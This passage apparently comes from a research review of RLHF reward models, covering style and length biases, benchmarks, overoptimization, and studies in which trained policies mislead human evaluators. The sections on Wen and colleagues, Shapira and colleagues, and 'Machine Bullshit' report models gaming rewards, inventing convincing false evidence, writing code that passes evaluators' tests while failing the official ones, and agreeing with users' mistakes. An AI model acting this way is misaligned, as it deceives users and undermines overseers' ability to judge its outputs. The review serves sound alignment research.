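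Adding HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The two models' scores covered similar ranges, so HH-RLHF weakened this model's preference for eloquence rather than just changing the scale. The preference must have come from the earlier training data, which included web answers and summaries, or from the underlying language model. Eloquence still added more than a third as many points as harmlessness. Because the target features don't include factual accuracy, the study doesn't show whether eloquence would outweigh an error.

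After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, down from 43%. These include 8% of pairs that the earlier model had ranked correctly. Many of the labels it did not match were doubtful. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two answers as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of all pairs.

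Revel and colleagues also had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positivity had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by about 12% or 13% when the preferred answer became less positive or the rejected one became more positive. Changes in eloquence had no significant effect, so this test gives little evidence that small changes in fluency can reverse a ranking.

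Studies like this can only find features that someone thought to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to discover features. This is a neural network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into a small number of active features, which people can then describe in words. The paper reports that a few readable features account for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. In an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in each of six datasets. One of them was "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers".

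That makes shortcuts easy to learn, though a feature that predicts preferences can be a real part of quality. The method also separates the preferences raters expressed from what a dataset can measure, which depends on how the paired answers differ.

### Fluent wrong answers and plain correct ones

None of these audits counted how often a fluent wrong answer appears beside a plain correct one. The label audits compared verdicts without checking facts, and the style audits measured features without checking whether each answer was correct. Researchers could count such pairs by taking questions with known answers, marking both responses in each pair, and seeing how often the more polished one is wrong. In the earlier shortcut calculation, this proportion determined whether polish outweighed an imperfect check for correctness.

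In the Skywork sample, when one answer was structured and the other wasn't, the unstructured one won 34.5% of the time. The labels don't record why, and it could have won because it was correct, more concise or better suited to the question.

HH-RLHF may contain few pairs in which one answer is much more polished than the other. Both answers usually came from closely related models, and Shen and colleagues found that they were much more alike than the paired answers in UltraFeedback. Collecting more pairs of the same kind might not help. When Shen and colleagues used more training data, scores on RewardBench often didn't improve and sometimes fell.

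UltraFeedback has more varied answers, written by four language models for each prompt. GPT-4 rated them separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the average rating determined which answer was preferred. Zhang and colleagues found less formatting skew in this dataset and suggest the separate ratings may be the reason. But GPT-4 can also miss errors, and averaging lets high ratings for other qualities offset a low rating for truthfulness.

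The leading laboratories keep their preference data private. Shen and colleagues noted in 2024 that technical reports on top models stressed the quality of this data but gave little or no detail. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and its answers came from much weaker models than today's. A laboratory that hires experts or deliberately collects fluent wrong answers could have far fewer of these problems.

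## Tests that give reward models a correct and a polished wrong answer

Researchers can test how a reward model scores a polished wrong answer against a plain correct one by writing both answers themselves. Audits of training data can't show this. The most informative tests use matched pairs of answers that differ only in correctness, only in style, or in both.

In the earlier example, the short, correct sunlight answer scored 1.2 and the long, wrong one scored 2.0. Suppose a researcher adds the two missing combinations, and the short, wrong answer scores 0.7 and the long, correct one scores 2.5. Correctness then adds 0.5 points in either style, and the long style adds 1.3 points whether or not the answer is right. This reward model detects the error but gives more weight to style.

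A reward model that prefers long answers can still score well on an ordinary test, because it fails only when the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long, and the test may include few such pairs. RewardBench often takes the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that a reward model can do well on such pairs by recognizing the stronger model's style.

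### Right and wrong answers in three styles

RM-Bench covers chat, math, code and safety. For the chat part, Liu and colleagues took 519 factual questions from AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot prompts, and had GPT-4o answer them. They then showed GPT-4o 23 examples of how to insert an error, such as giving the human knee a third cruciate ligament, and had it insert errors into its own answers. After human annotators checked that the original answers were correct and the altered ones wrong, 183 questions remained. For math and code, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one wrong attempt, using known answers or unit tests to tell them apart.

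GPT-4o's answers were long and used formatting such as headings and bold text. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, and summarized that version to make a concise one. Each prompt has three correct and three wrong answers, which make nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues call the three comparisons with matching styles normal, the three where the correct answer has the richer style easy, and the three where the wrong answer does hard. Guessing would score 50% on each group. A reward model that always preferred the richer style would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones.

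The table shows chat results for seven of the nearly 40 reward models tested. The three 13B (13-billion-parameter) models started from the same language model, and each was trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset. SOLAR is a chat model trained with DPO, so its scores are calculated from its own probabilities.

| Reward model | Correct answer richer (easy) | Same style (normal) | Wrong answer richer (hard) |
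|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% |
| FsfairX | 93.3% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| 13B, Stack Exchange votes | 89.1% | 67.2% | 20.2% |
| 13B, Chatbot Arena votes | 87.6% | 54.3% | 12.6% |
| 13B, HH-RLHF | 61.2% | 59.7% | 52.8% |
| SOLAR | 72.9% | 82.7% | 80.3% |

The Skywork model had the highest average score on the whole benchmark. But when the wrong chat answer had the richer style, it ranked the correct answer first in only 186 of 549 comparisons (34%), well below chance. When the styles matched, it ranked the correct answer first 80% of the time, so it could usually detect the error. The 46-point drop suggests that it failed because it used style as a shortcut, rather than because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

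The paper's headline figure for this model, 46.6% accuracy on hard comparisons, is an average across chat, math, code and safety. The safety pairs compare a refusal with a reply that complies, and the average implies that the model got about 93% of the hard ones right. Its average accuracy on hard comparisons in the other three subjects is 31%.

Math seems to combine weaker error detection with the effect of style. The Skywork model was right 66% of the time when the styles matched. When the wrong solution had the richer style, that fell to 28%, so style reversed many of the rankings the model had gotten right. Nemotron-340B-Reward's correctness scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped in math and code, even though it scores verbosity separately.

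The three 13B models show how much the training data matters. The one trained on Arena votes nearly always gave the richer chat answer a higher score. The one trained on HH-RLHF was much less sensitive to style, which fits the earlier finding that this dataset weakened a reward model's preference for eloquence. But it was also poor at detecting errors, with a hard accuracy of only 36% in math. SOLAR did slightly better when the wrong chat answer was richer than when the correct one was, so the bias can also favor plainer answers.

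RM-Bench doesn't include human choices between its answers, so it can't show whether human raters would make the same mistakes as reward models. Its concise chat answers average 40 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words), while its detailed ones average more than 350. Some people might prefer a full explanation with one wrong detail to a single correct sentence.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect the size of the score gap. In one example, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47, and adding a clause to the wrong version raised it to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 0.18 lead over the correct sentence predicts that about 54% of raters would choose the longer, wrong one. Researchers still use RM-Bench, for example in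 *AdaJudge* (2026), which proposes a new reward model design.

### Induced and natural errors

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* as a harder successor to RewardBench. Its factuality part contains 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Each question comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The reward model has to score the accurate one highest, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

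Nine language models wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to include subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. To check the labels, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate of the four answers to each question, and they dropped the roughly 30% of questions on which it disagreed with GPT-4o. They also spot-checked the results themselves.

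Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers contained natural errors, the kind that models make without being told to. Malik and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models are good at spotting induced errors. Some induced errors may be easy to spot because they sound odd. One wrong answer about cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus", which many readers would suspect even without knowing the rules. A natural error is text that a language model gave a high probability, and a reward model built from a similar language model may rate it as just as plausible.

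Labeling mistakes could also explain part of the difference. If GPT-4o and Claude misjudge natural errors more often, some reward models are marked wrong for correct judgments. The final test mixes natural and induced errors to keep enough questions, so its scores may overstate how well reward models detect the errors that policies actually make. RM-Bench's chat questions raise the same concern because all their errors are induced.

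In the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest overall score, 84.1%, and scores 84.6% on factuality. It still led the leaderboard when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it for *One Bias After Another*. LMUnit, a language model that acts as a judge, has the highest factuality score, 87.2%, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4 and 75.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A score of 84.6% means that the reward model ranked at least one wrong answer above the correct one on about 15% of the questions. Each question has three wrong answers, so the model misranked between 5% and 15% of the individual pairs of correct and wrong answers. That is far better than the results on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, but RewardBench 2 does not deliberately give the wrong answers a richer style. It therefore tests whether a reward model can detect errors, without testing whether style outweighs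 them.

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on two datasets. Models trained on Tulu's 270,000 pairs scored roughly 8 to 13 points higher on factuality than models trained on Skywork's 80,000, but the Skywork data helped more with safety and staying on topic. Tulu's larger size may account for some of the factuality gain. Some could also come from learning to agree with GPT-4o, which supplied both Tulu's labels and the first round of labels for the factuality test.

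### Errors in long answers

A short error may be easier to miss in a long answer. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Long-form RewardBench*, whose answers range from 200 tokens to more than 30,000. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote grading criteria and scored the answers, then Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the chosen answer was better than three rejected ones. These labels reflect overall quality as well as accuracy. The chosen answers tend to be longer than the rejected ones (in the question-answering part, they average 1,463 tokens against 1,013), so a reward model that prefers longer answers would score higher. A small Skywork model had the highest overall score, 74.9%.

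The math part compares two solutions at a time to problems with known answers. Most conventional reward models ranked about 70% of these pairs correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 90% correctly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to reason in writing before choosing. That ability probably helps but doesn't guarantee a high score, since Claude Opus 4 scored 80% and GPT-4o 73%.

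For a more closely matched test, the researchers then had Gemini 2.5 write answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted false statements into one copy of each answer and similar true statements at the same places in another. A conventional Skywork reward model was most accurate when the errors came near the end. GPT-4o did worse on longer answers and on errors in the middle.

Length made little difference to the Skywork model, but the test added one false statement per 1,000 tokens. An 8,000-token answer therefore contained eight errors, and that number may have offset the difficulty of finding each one. The test covered only one model of each type, so the patterns may not hold for others. A reward model like this one might detect the sunlight error in the last line but miss it halfway through a long explanation.

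### Biases in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested a 2023 OpenAssistant reward model built on the language model DeBERTa, and four newer models near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. To measure the effect of length, they collected solutions to school math problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They had Llama 3.1 8B expand each correct solution to about 477 words. If length had no effect, the correct solution would score higher than the wrong one as often after the expansion as before.

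The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and measured how much less often the reward model ranked it above a confident wrong one. The agreement test used only questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly. It added a wrong guess by the user to the prompt and counted how often the model then ranked the answer matching the guess higher.

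| Reward model | Correct solution wins, short version | Correct solution wins, long version | Accuracy lost to hedging | Sides with user's wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
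| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |

The DeBERTa model failed to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it scored longer ones higher. All four newer models favored shorter solutions, sometimes scoring a short, wrong solution above a long, correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Llama's rewriting may also have added mistakes that justified lower scores. A reward model that penalizes length on math problems may still favor rich formatting or a confident tone.

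Missing knowledge is less likely to explain the agreement results, because every reward model had ranked the correct answer highest before the user made a guess. Even the most resistant model, Skywork-Qwen-8B, ranked the wrong guess above the correct answer almost a quarter of the time. The position of the correct option also affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

The researchers tried to remove these biases without retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the whole answer as a list of numbers, h. To isolate length, they averaged these lists over long solutions, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to a direction of length one, p. They then replaced h with

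h − (p·h)p

where p·h measures how far an answer's representation extends in the direction associated with length.

If the final layer is a weighted sum with weights w, this subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from the score. Suppose w·p is 0.4, and p·h is 3 for the long sunlight answer and 0.5 for the short one. The long, wrong answer drops by 1.2 points, from 2.0 to 0.8. The short, correct answer drops by only 0.2, from 1.2 to 1.0, so it now ranks first.

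Removing the length direction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long, correct solutions from 56% to 76%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71% to 81%. Skywork-Llama-8B gained only two points, which could be due to chance. A similar correction for hedging reduced the average loss from about 23 points to roughly zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point after either correction. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to new math problems, the length correction raised the share of correct choices only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

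The method failed for agreement with the user, which can't be removed as a single direction without losing useful information. On math questions, the correction made AllenAI-Llama-8B favor users' wrong guesses 89% of the time, up from 76%. When the model had been wrong and the user suggested the correct answer, the rate at which it favored the suggestion fell from 96% to 28%.

### Preferences for particular models' writing

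Some of a reward model's preference for certain styles may come from the language model it was built on. Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer 977 prompts, then compared how different reward models ranked the answers. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked answers from the model they were built on higher than other reward models did. Because every reward model ranked the same answers, differences in quality can't explain this. The preference was slight, but it remained when the researchers compared reward models trained on the same data.

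Fein and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 4,800 answers to real users' prompts. They used ten language models to measure how probable each answer was under one model compared with the others, then correlated this with the reward scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They roughly estimate that similarity to a particular model's writing accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases. Some of that could reflect quality, if answers typical of a good model tend to be better.

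Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) report much larger distortions in *CHARM*. They compared five reward models' average scores for various language models with Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, which summarize votes by visitors. The two mostly agreed, but the reward models greatly overvalued Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model with extra preference training. Elo ratings imply a rate at which voters should prefer one model, O, to another, R:

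P(O preferred to R) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of R − Elo of O)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected preference rate of 50%, and a 100-point lead gives about 64%. Zhu and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between this expected rate, P, and the rate implied by the reward scores, divided by P or 1 − P, whichever was larger. For example, if voters are expected to prefer a model 40% of the time but the reward scores imply 78%, the mismatch is 0.38/0.60, or about 0.63. When they compared the small Gemma model with GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models.

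For the Skywork reward model, the mismatch was 0.89 on factual questions and 0.32 on math and reasoning. This means the reward model scored Gemma's answers higher than voters' ratings would predict. The overvaluation seems especially strong where accuracy matters, but the mismatch doesn't show that the answers were wrong, because voters aren't fact-checkers. Many of the small models with high reward scores had also received preference training, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that shared training methods or data are responsible.

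Their remedy subtracts a constant from the overvalued model's scores so that its win rate matches the Elo prediction. They used the adjusted scores to relabel 20,000 pairs, then trained the reward models further on those pairs. The adjustment lowered the ratio of emojis in preferred answers to emojis in rejected ones from 2.4 to 0.6. The Skywork model's average accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions rose from 68.7% to 73.9%.

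However, most of the gains came from comparisons in which the wrong answer didn't have the richer style. When it did, the Skywork model's accuracy across all four subjects rose from 47.5% to 49.3%, and three of the other four reward models got worse. Correcting a preference for one model's writing therefore did little to stop reward models from favoring style over correctness.

### Features inside a reward model

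The tests so far infer what a reward model rewards from its scores. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post by Logan Riggs, examines the internals of a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Riggs used sparse autoencoders, with about 32,000 features at each of six layers, to remove individual features and measure how the score changed. A change in score after removing a feature is stronger evidence that the model was using it than a correlation would be.

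One feature responded to "I don't know" and lowered the score. In one example, removing the feature raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. In another, "I don't know" was the intended reply but scored lower than a statement that Paris is the capital of France. Web addresses also lowered the score, while features for thanks and for conceding that the user was right raised it. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about France's capital increased its score.

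A commenter, nostalgebraist, looked for the source of two of these preferences in the training data. When only one of two replies contained a web address, the reply with the address won 199 times and lost 940. When only one contained "I don't know", that reply won 165 times and lost 230. As in the earlier US election example, raters may have had good reason to reject a reply that only admitted ignorance.

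The findings may not carry over to other reward models. This one was weak, and Riggs examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps. The test conversations were short and artificial, so the model may score ordinary replies more sensibly. Removing the features often did not close the whole score gap, so other features were contributing too. Even so, the study shows that a reward model can add points for phrases unrelated to whether an answer is correct.

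### From test scores to trained policies

A high test score is useful mainly if it predicts how well the reward model works in practice. RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers per prompt, and the average quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. Of the benchmark's six parts, factuality was the best predictor.

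The benchmark was much less reliable for reinforcement learning. The researchers used PPO to train policies with 17 different reward models, all starting from a Tulu model that averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. A Tulu-based reward model that scored only 55.6% on RewardBench 2 raised the policy's average to 60.7, while a Llama-based one that scored 72.9% raised it only to 54.5. Policies also did worse when their reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts than they were. Developers who just pick the top-ranked reward model could therefore end up with a worse policy.

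For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues compared reward models' scores with the results of policies trained on math, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55, higher than the original RewardBench's 0.21, but it came from only four reward models and could be chance (p = 0.07). Among those four, the models that were better at scoring a correct answer above a more elaborate wrong one produced policies whose ratings depended less on length and formatting. Neither study measured how often the trained policies gave polished wrong answers. The benchmarks also use a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy in training keeps writing new ones.

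## What happens when a language model is trained on these rewards

In several experiments, researchers trained language models on imperfect rewards and tracked how the length, persuasiveness and accuracy of the models' answers changed as the reward rose. The best-known study concluded that RLHF teaches language models to mislead people, but critics have since found serious flaws in its setup.

### Rising scores and falling quality

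To see when a higher reward stops meaning a better answer, researchers have to measure quality many times during optimization. Paying people to do this is expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the true measure of quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

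The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, the gold score closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

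Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 draws. The gold score is 1.25 at the peak and falls to 1.16 by 60,000 draws, while the proxy score keeps rising. These constants are invented, but the researchers did choose their formula using data from at most 1,000 draws and then test it at 60,000.

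Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

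Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, but by less than expected. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. The data would have a coverage gap because they contained no answers that were too long.

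However, the gold score does not measure truth. The gold model learned from raters' choices, so if those raters missed an error, or the model learned to favor polish, a fluent wrong answer could get a high gold score. The experiment would then count the error as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The gold and proxy models also share the GPT-3 architecture and may make some of the same errors. Accuracy could therefore start to fall well before the gold score does.

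The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. It found that the reinforcement learning formula fit these methods well, and that smaller models and models that stayed closer to the reference model relied more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often took the proxy as given, without examining how far a policy can safely move on a given amount of preference data.

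### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the increase in a policy's reward came from longer answers. They trained reward models on three datasets: human comparisons from WebGPT, 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers labeled by votes, and RLCD, a set of conversations with automatically generated preferences. They then used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter Llama models on each reward.

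Longer answers scored higher with all three reward models. To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward within each group before and after PPO. A gain within a group can't come from a large change in length.

| Reward model's training data | Average length before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
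|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange votes | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% |

With the reward model trained on votes, a little under half of the gain came from longer answers. Length may have mattered less there because the answers were already close to the maximum the researchers allowed. Scores on technical questions may also depend more on features other than length. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from after training were similar in length to those from before. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which limited the growth in length, the figure was 15%.

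The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

where L is a target length. On WebGPT's questions, simulated raters (language models standing in for people) preferred the resulting policy to the original one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack Exchange, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. The simulated raters may themselves have favored longer answers. But when the researchers simply picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, despite being longer on average than the answers from the length-trained policy. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to add description instead.

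In the training data, the longer answer won only slightly more often, in 56% of the WebGPT pairs and 60% of the Stack Exchange pairs. Most pairs were hard for the reward models to learn, and when a model was confidently wrong about one, it had usually favored the longer answer. After the researchers balanced the Stack Exchange pairs by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%. Yet the policy trained on it wrote shorter answers than the original model, and simulated raters preferred them to the ordinary PPO policy's answers 57% of the time. The reward model trained on balanced WebGPT pairs barely beat chance.

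The experiment by Singhal and colleagues shows that PPO can exploit a shortcut, but they didn't check whether the answers were correct. A longer answer may contain more errors, more useful information or both.

### Wrong answers that convinced more people

Testing this problem directly requires measuring correctness and human approval separately, so *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward is whether an answer is correct. The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is the automatic score used in PPO as a substitute for the human reward.

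The reading comprehension task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

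The researchers trained the reading model, Llama 2 7B, in two separate runs. One used a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other used one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people evaluated programs. The evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

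To measure the human reward, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the full passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO. Each group judged both versions' answers to 250 questions.

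| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, so it explains little of the higher approval. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 on APPS. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't account for the increase. Less effort by the evaluators can't explain it either, because the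 readers used their full three minutes in both cases and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

With the task-specific reward, overall approval rose much less than the false positive rate. About half of the reading answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers would alone have raised overall approval by about 12 points. Evaluators therefore probably also accepted fewer correct answers. Their judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

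The evaluators' written reasons suggest that PPO changed how the reading model argued for wrong answers. Before PPO, it often contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence. Afterward, its arguments stuck to one conclusion, and their logical gaps were harder to spot. It also invented more convincing evidence and picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong option. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds toward open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more money, and supported it with what looked like a quotation full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed, citing those statistics.

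The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators relied on their own tests instead, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

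As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose far less than with the other rewards. On the reading task, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more persuasive.

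### The missing stories

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, disputes whether this was standard RLHF. When Lukas Fluri and Aaryan Chandna reran the original code for QuALITY with the Arena reward model, the reward rose while accuracy slipped, as Wen et al. had reported. But the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

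The code turned out to cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before the policy saw it. Fluri and Chandna had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. This left little room for accuracy to improve under any reward. Unless the options themselves hinted at the answer, a policy that had to guess on 87% of the questions would get about 57% right even if it answered all the others correctly.

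The reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, not the story. They therefore couldn't check whether a quotation was real, just as a reward model can't check a summary against a contract it hasn't been given. The paper never discusses the choice to leave out the story, although a table in its appendix shows that the inputs didn't include it.

The critics then trained a new policy against an Arena-style reward model and gave both models the full stories. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

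Because several things had changed at once, they also ran the new setup with the original cuts to the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories mattered for learning to answer correctly. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, as it had originally. This weakens the critics' claim that the missing text fully explains the original result, since the new model or the added reasoning must also have made a difference. Nobody showed the policy's wrong arguments to human evaluators, so it is unknown whether those arguments became more persuasive.

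The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that the 384-token limit may have encouraged dense code, which people find harder to read, but they did not rerun the training to test this.

Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in reinforcement learning software, and that smaller developers often can't afford to train on long ones. They said they had deliberately kept the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check a long source for every answer either. This argument has some merit, since a story of 5,000 tokens runs to nearly 4,000 words, far more than most people can read in three minutes. But a hurried rater can still search the story for a quotation or check a name, and the reward models couldn't because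 they didn't have the story. The judges in the earlier research that the reply cites also had other help in deciding which argument was right.

The human results still stand as measurements. People who had the full passage accepted more wrong answers after the model's training, and the critics did not repeat that study. They retrained only one of the three setups, the one that used the Arena reward model. But the claim that the increase happened under ordinary RLHF conditions no longer holds, because developers normally try to give a policy enough information to answer. The experiment doesn't show how much more misleading a policy becomes when they do.

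The dispute provides some of the best evidence that missing knowledge is a cause. When the reward model can't tell a true argument from a false one, training can still raise the reward by making arguments sound better. Wen and colleagues' control run supports this explanation. It probably used the same shortened stories, so the policy would have been just as poorly informed, but training with a reward that depended on the truth produced far fewer convincing falsehoods.

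The corrected run is consistent with the same explanation but doesn't isolate it, because both the policy and the reward model received the story. A cleaner test would give the story to only one of them at a time. If accuracy rose when only the policy could read it, the policy's lack of information would have been the main obstacle. If the policy could read the story but still learned to argue for wrong answers, the reward would be at fault. Neither result would apply much to questions like the one about sunlight, where a reward model probably encodes the fact already and the problem is how much weight it gives that fact.

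### Agreement, sales claims and factual errors

Later experiments avoid the problem of missing stories, though most measure something narrower than Wen and colleagues did. Shapira and colleagues tested their theory of sycophancy on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average than those that corrected the user.

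These averages predicted the effects of optimization. The researchers applied best-of-n to a different model's answers. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The model also agreed with mistakes more often overall after PPO training than before.

Training can increase agreement even when the rewards favor correction on most questions, possibly because reinforcement learning gives extra weight to the very highest scores. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 4. The agreeing replies average only 0.4, but the optimal policy multiplies each reply's probability by e^(r/β). With β = 1, the average multiplier is about 6.4 for agreement and 2.7 for correction, so a policy that started out agreeing half the time would end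 up agreeing about 70% of the time.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants for a user who wanted a product with a certain feature, and they had product information that the user couldn't see. The researchers varied whether this information showed the feature as present, absent or unknown for the cheapest product. Another language model then classified what the assistant told the user.

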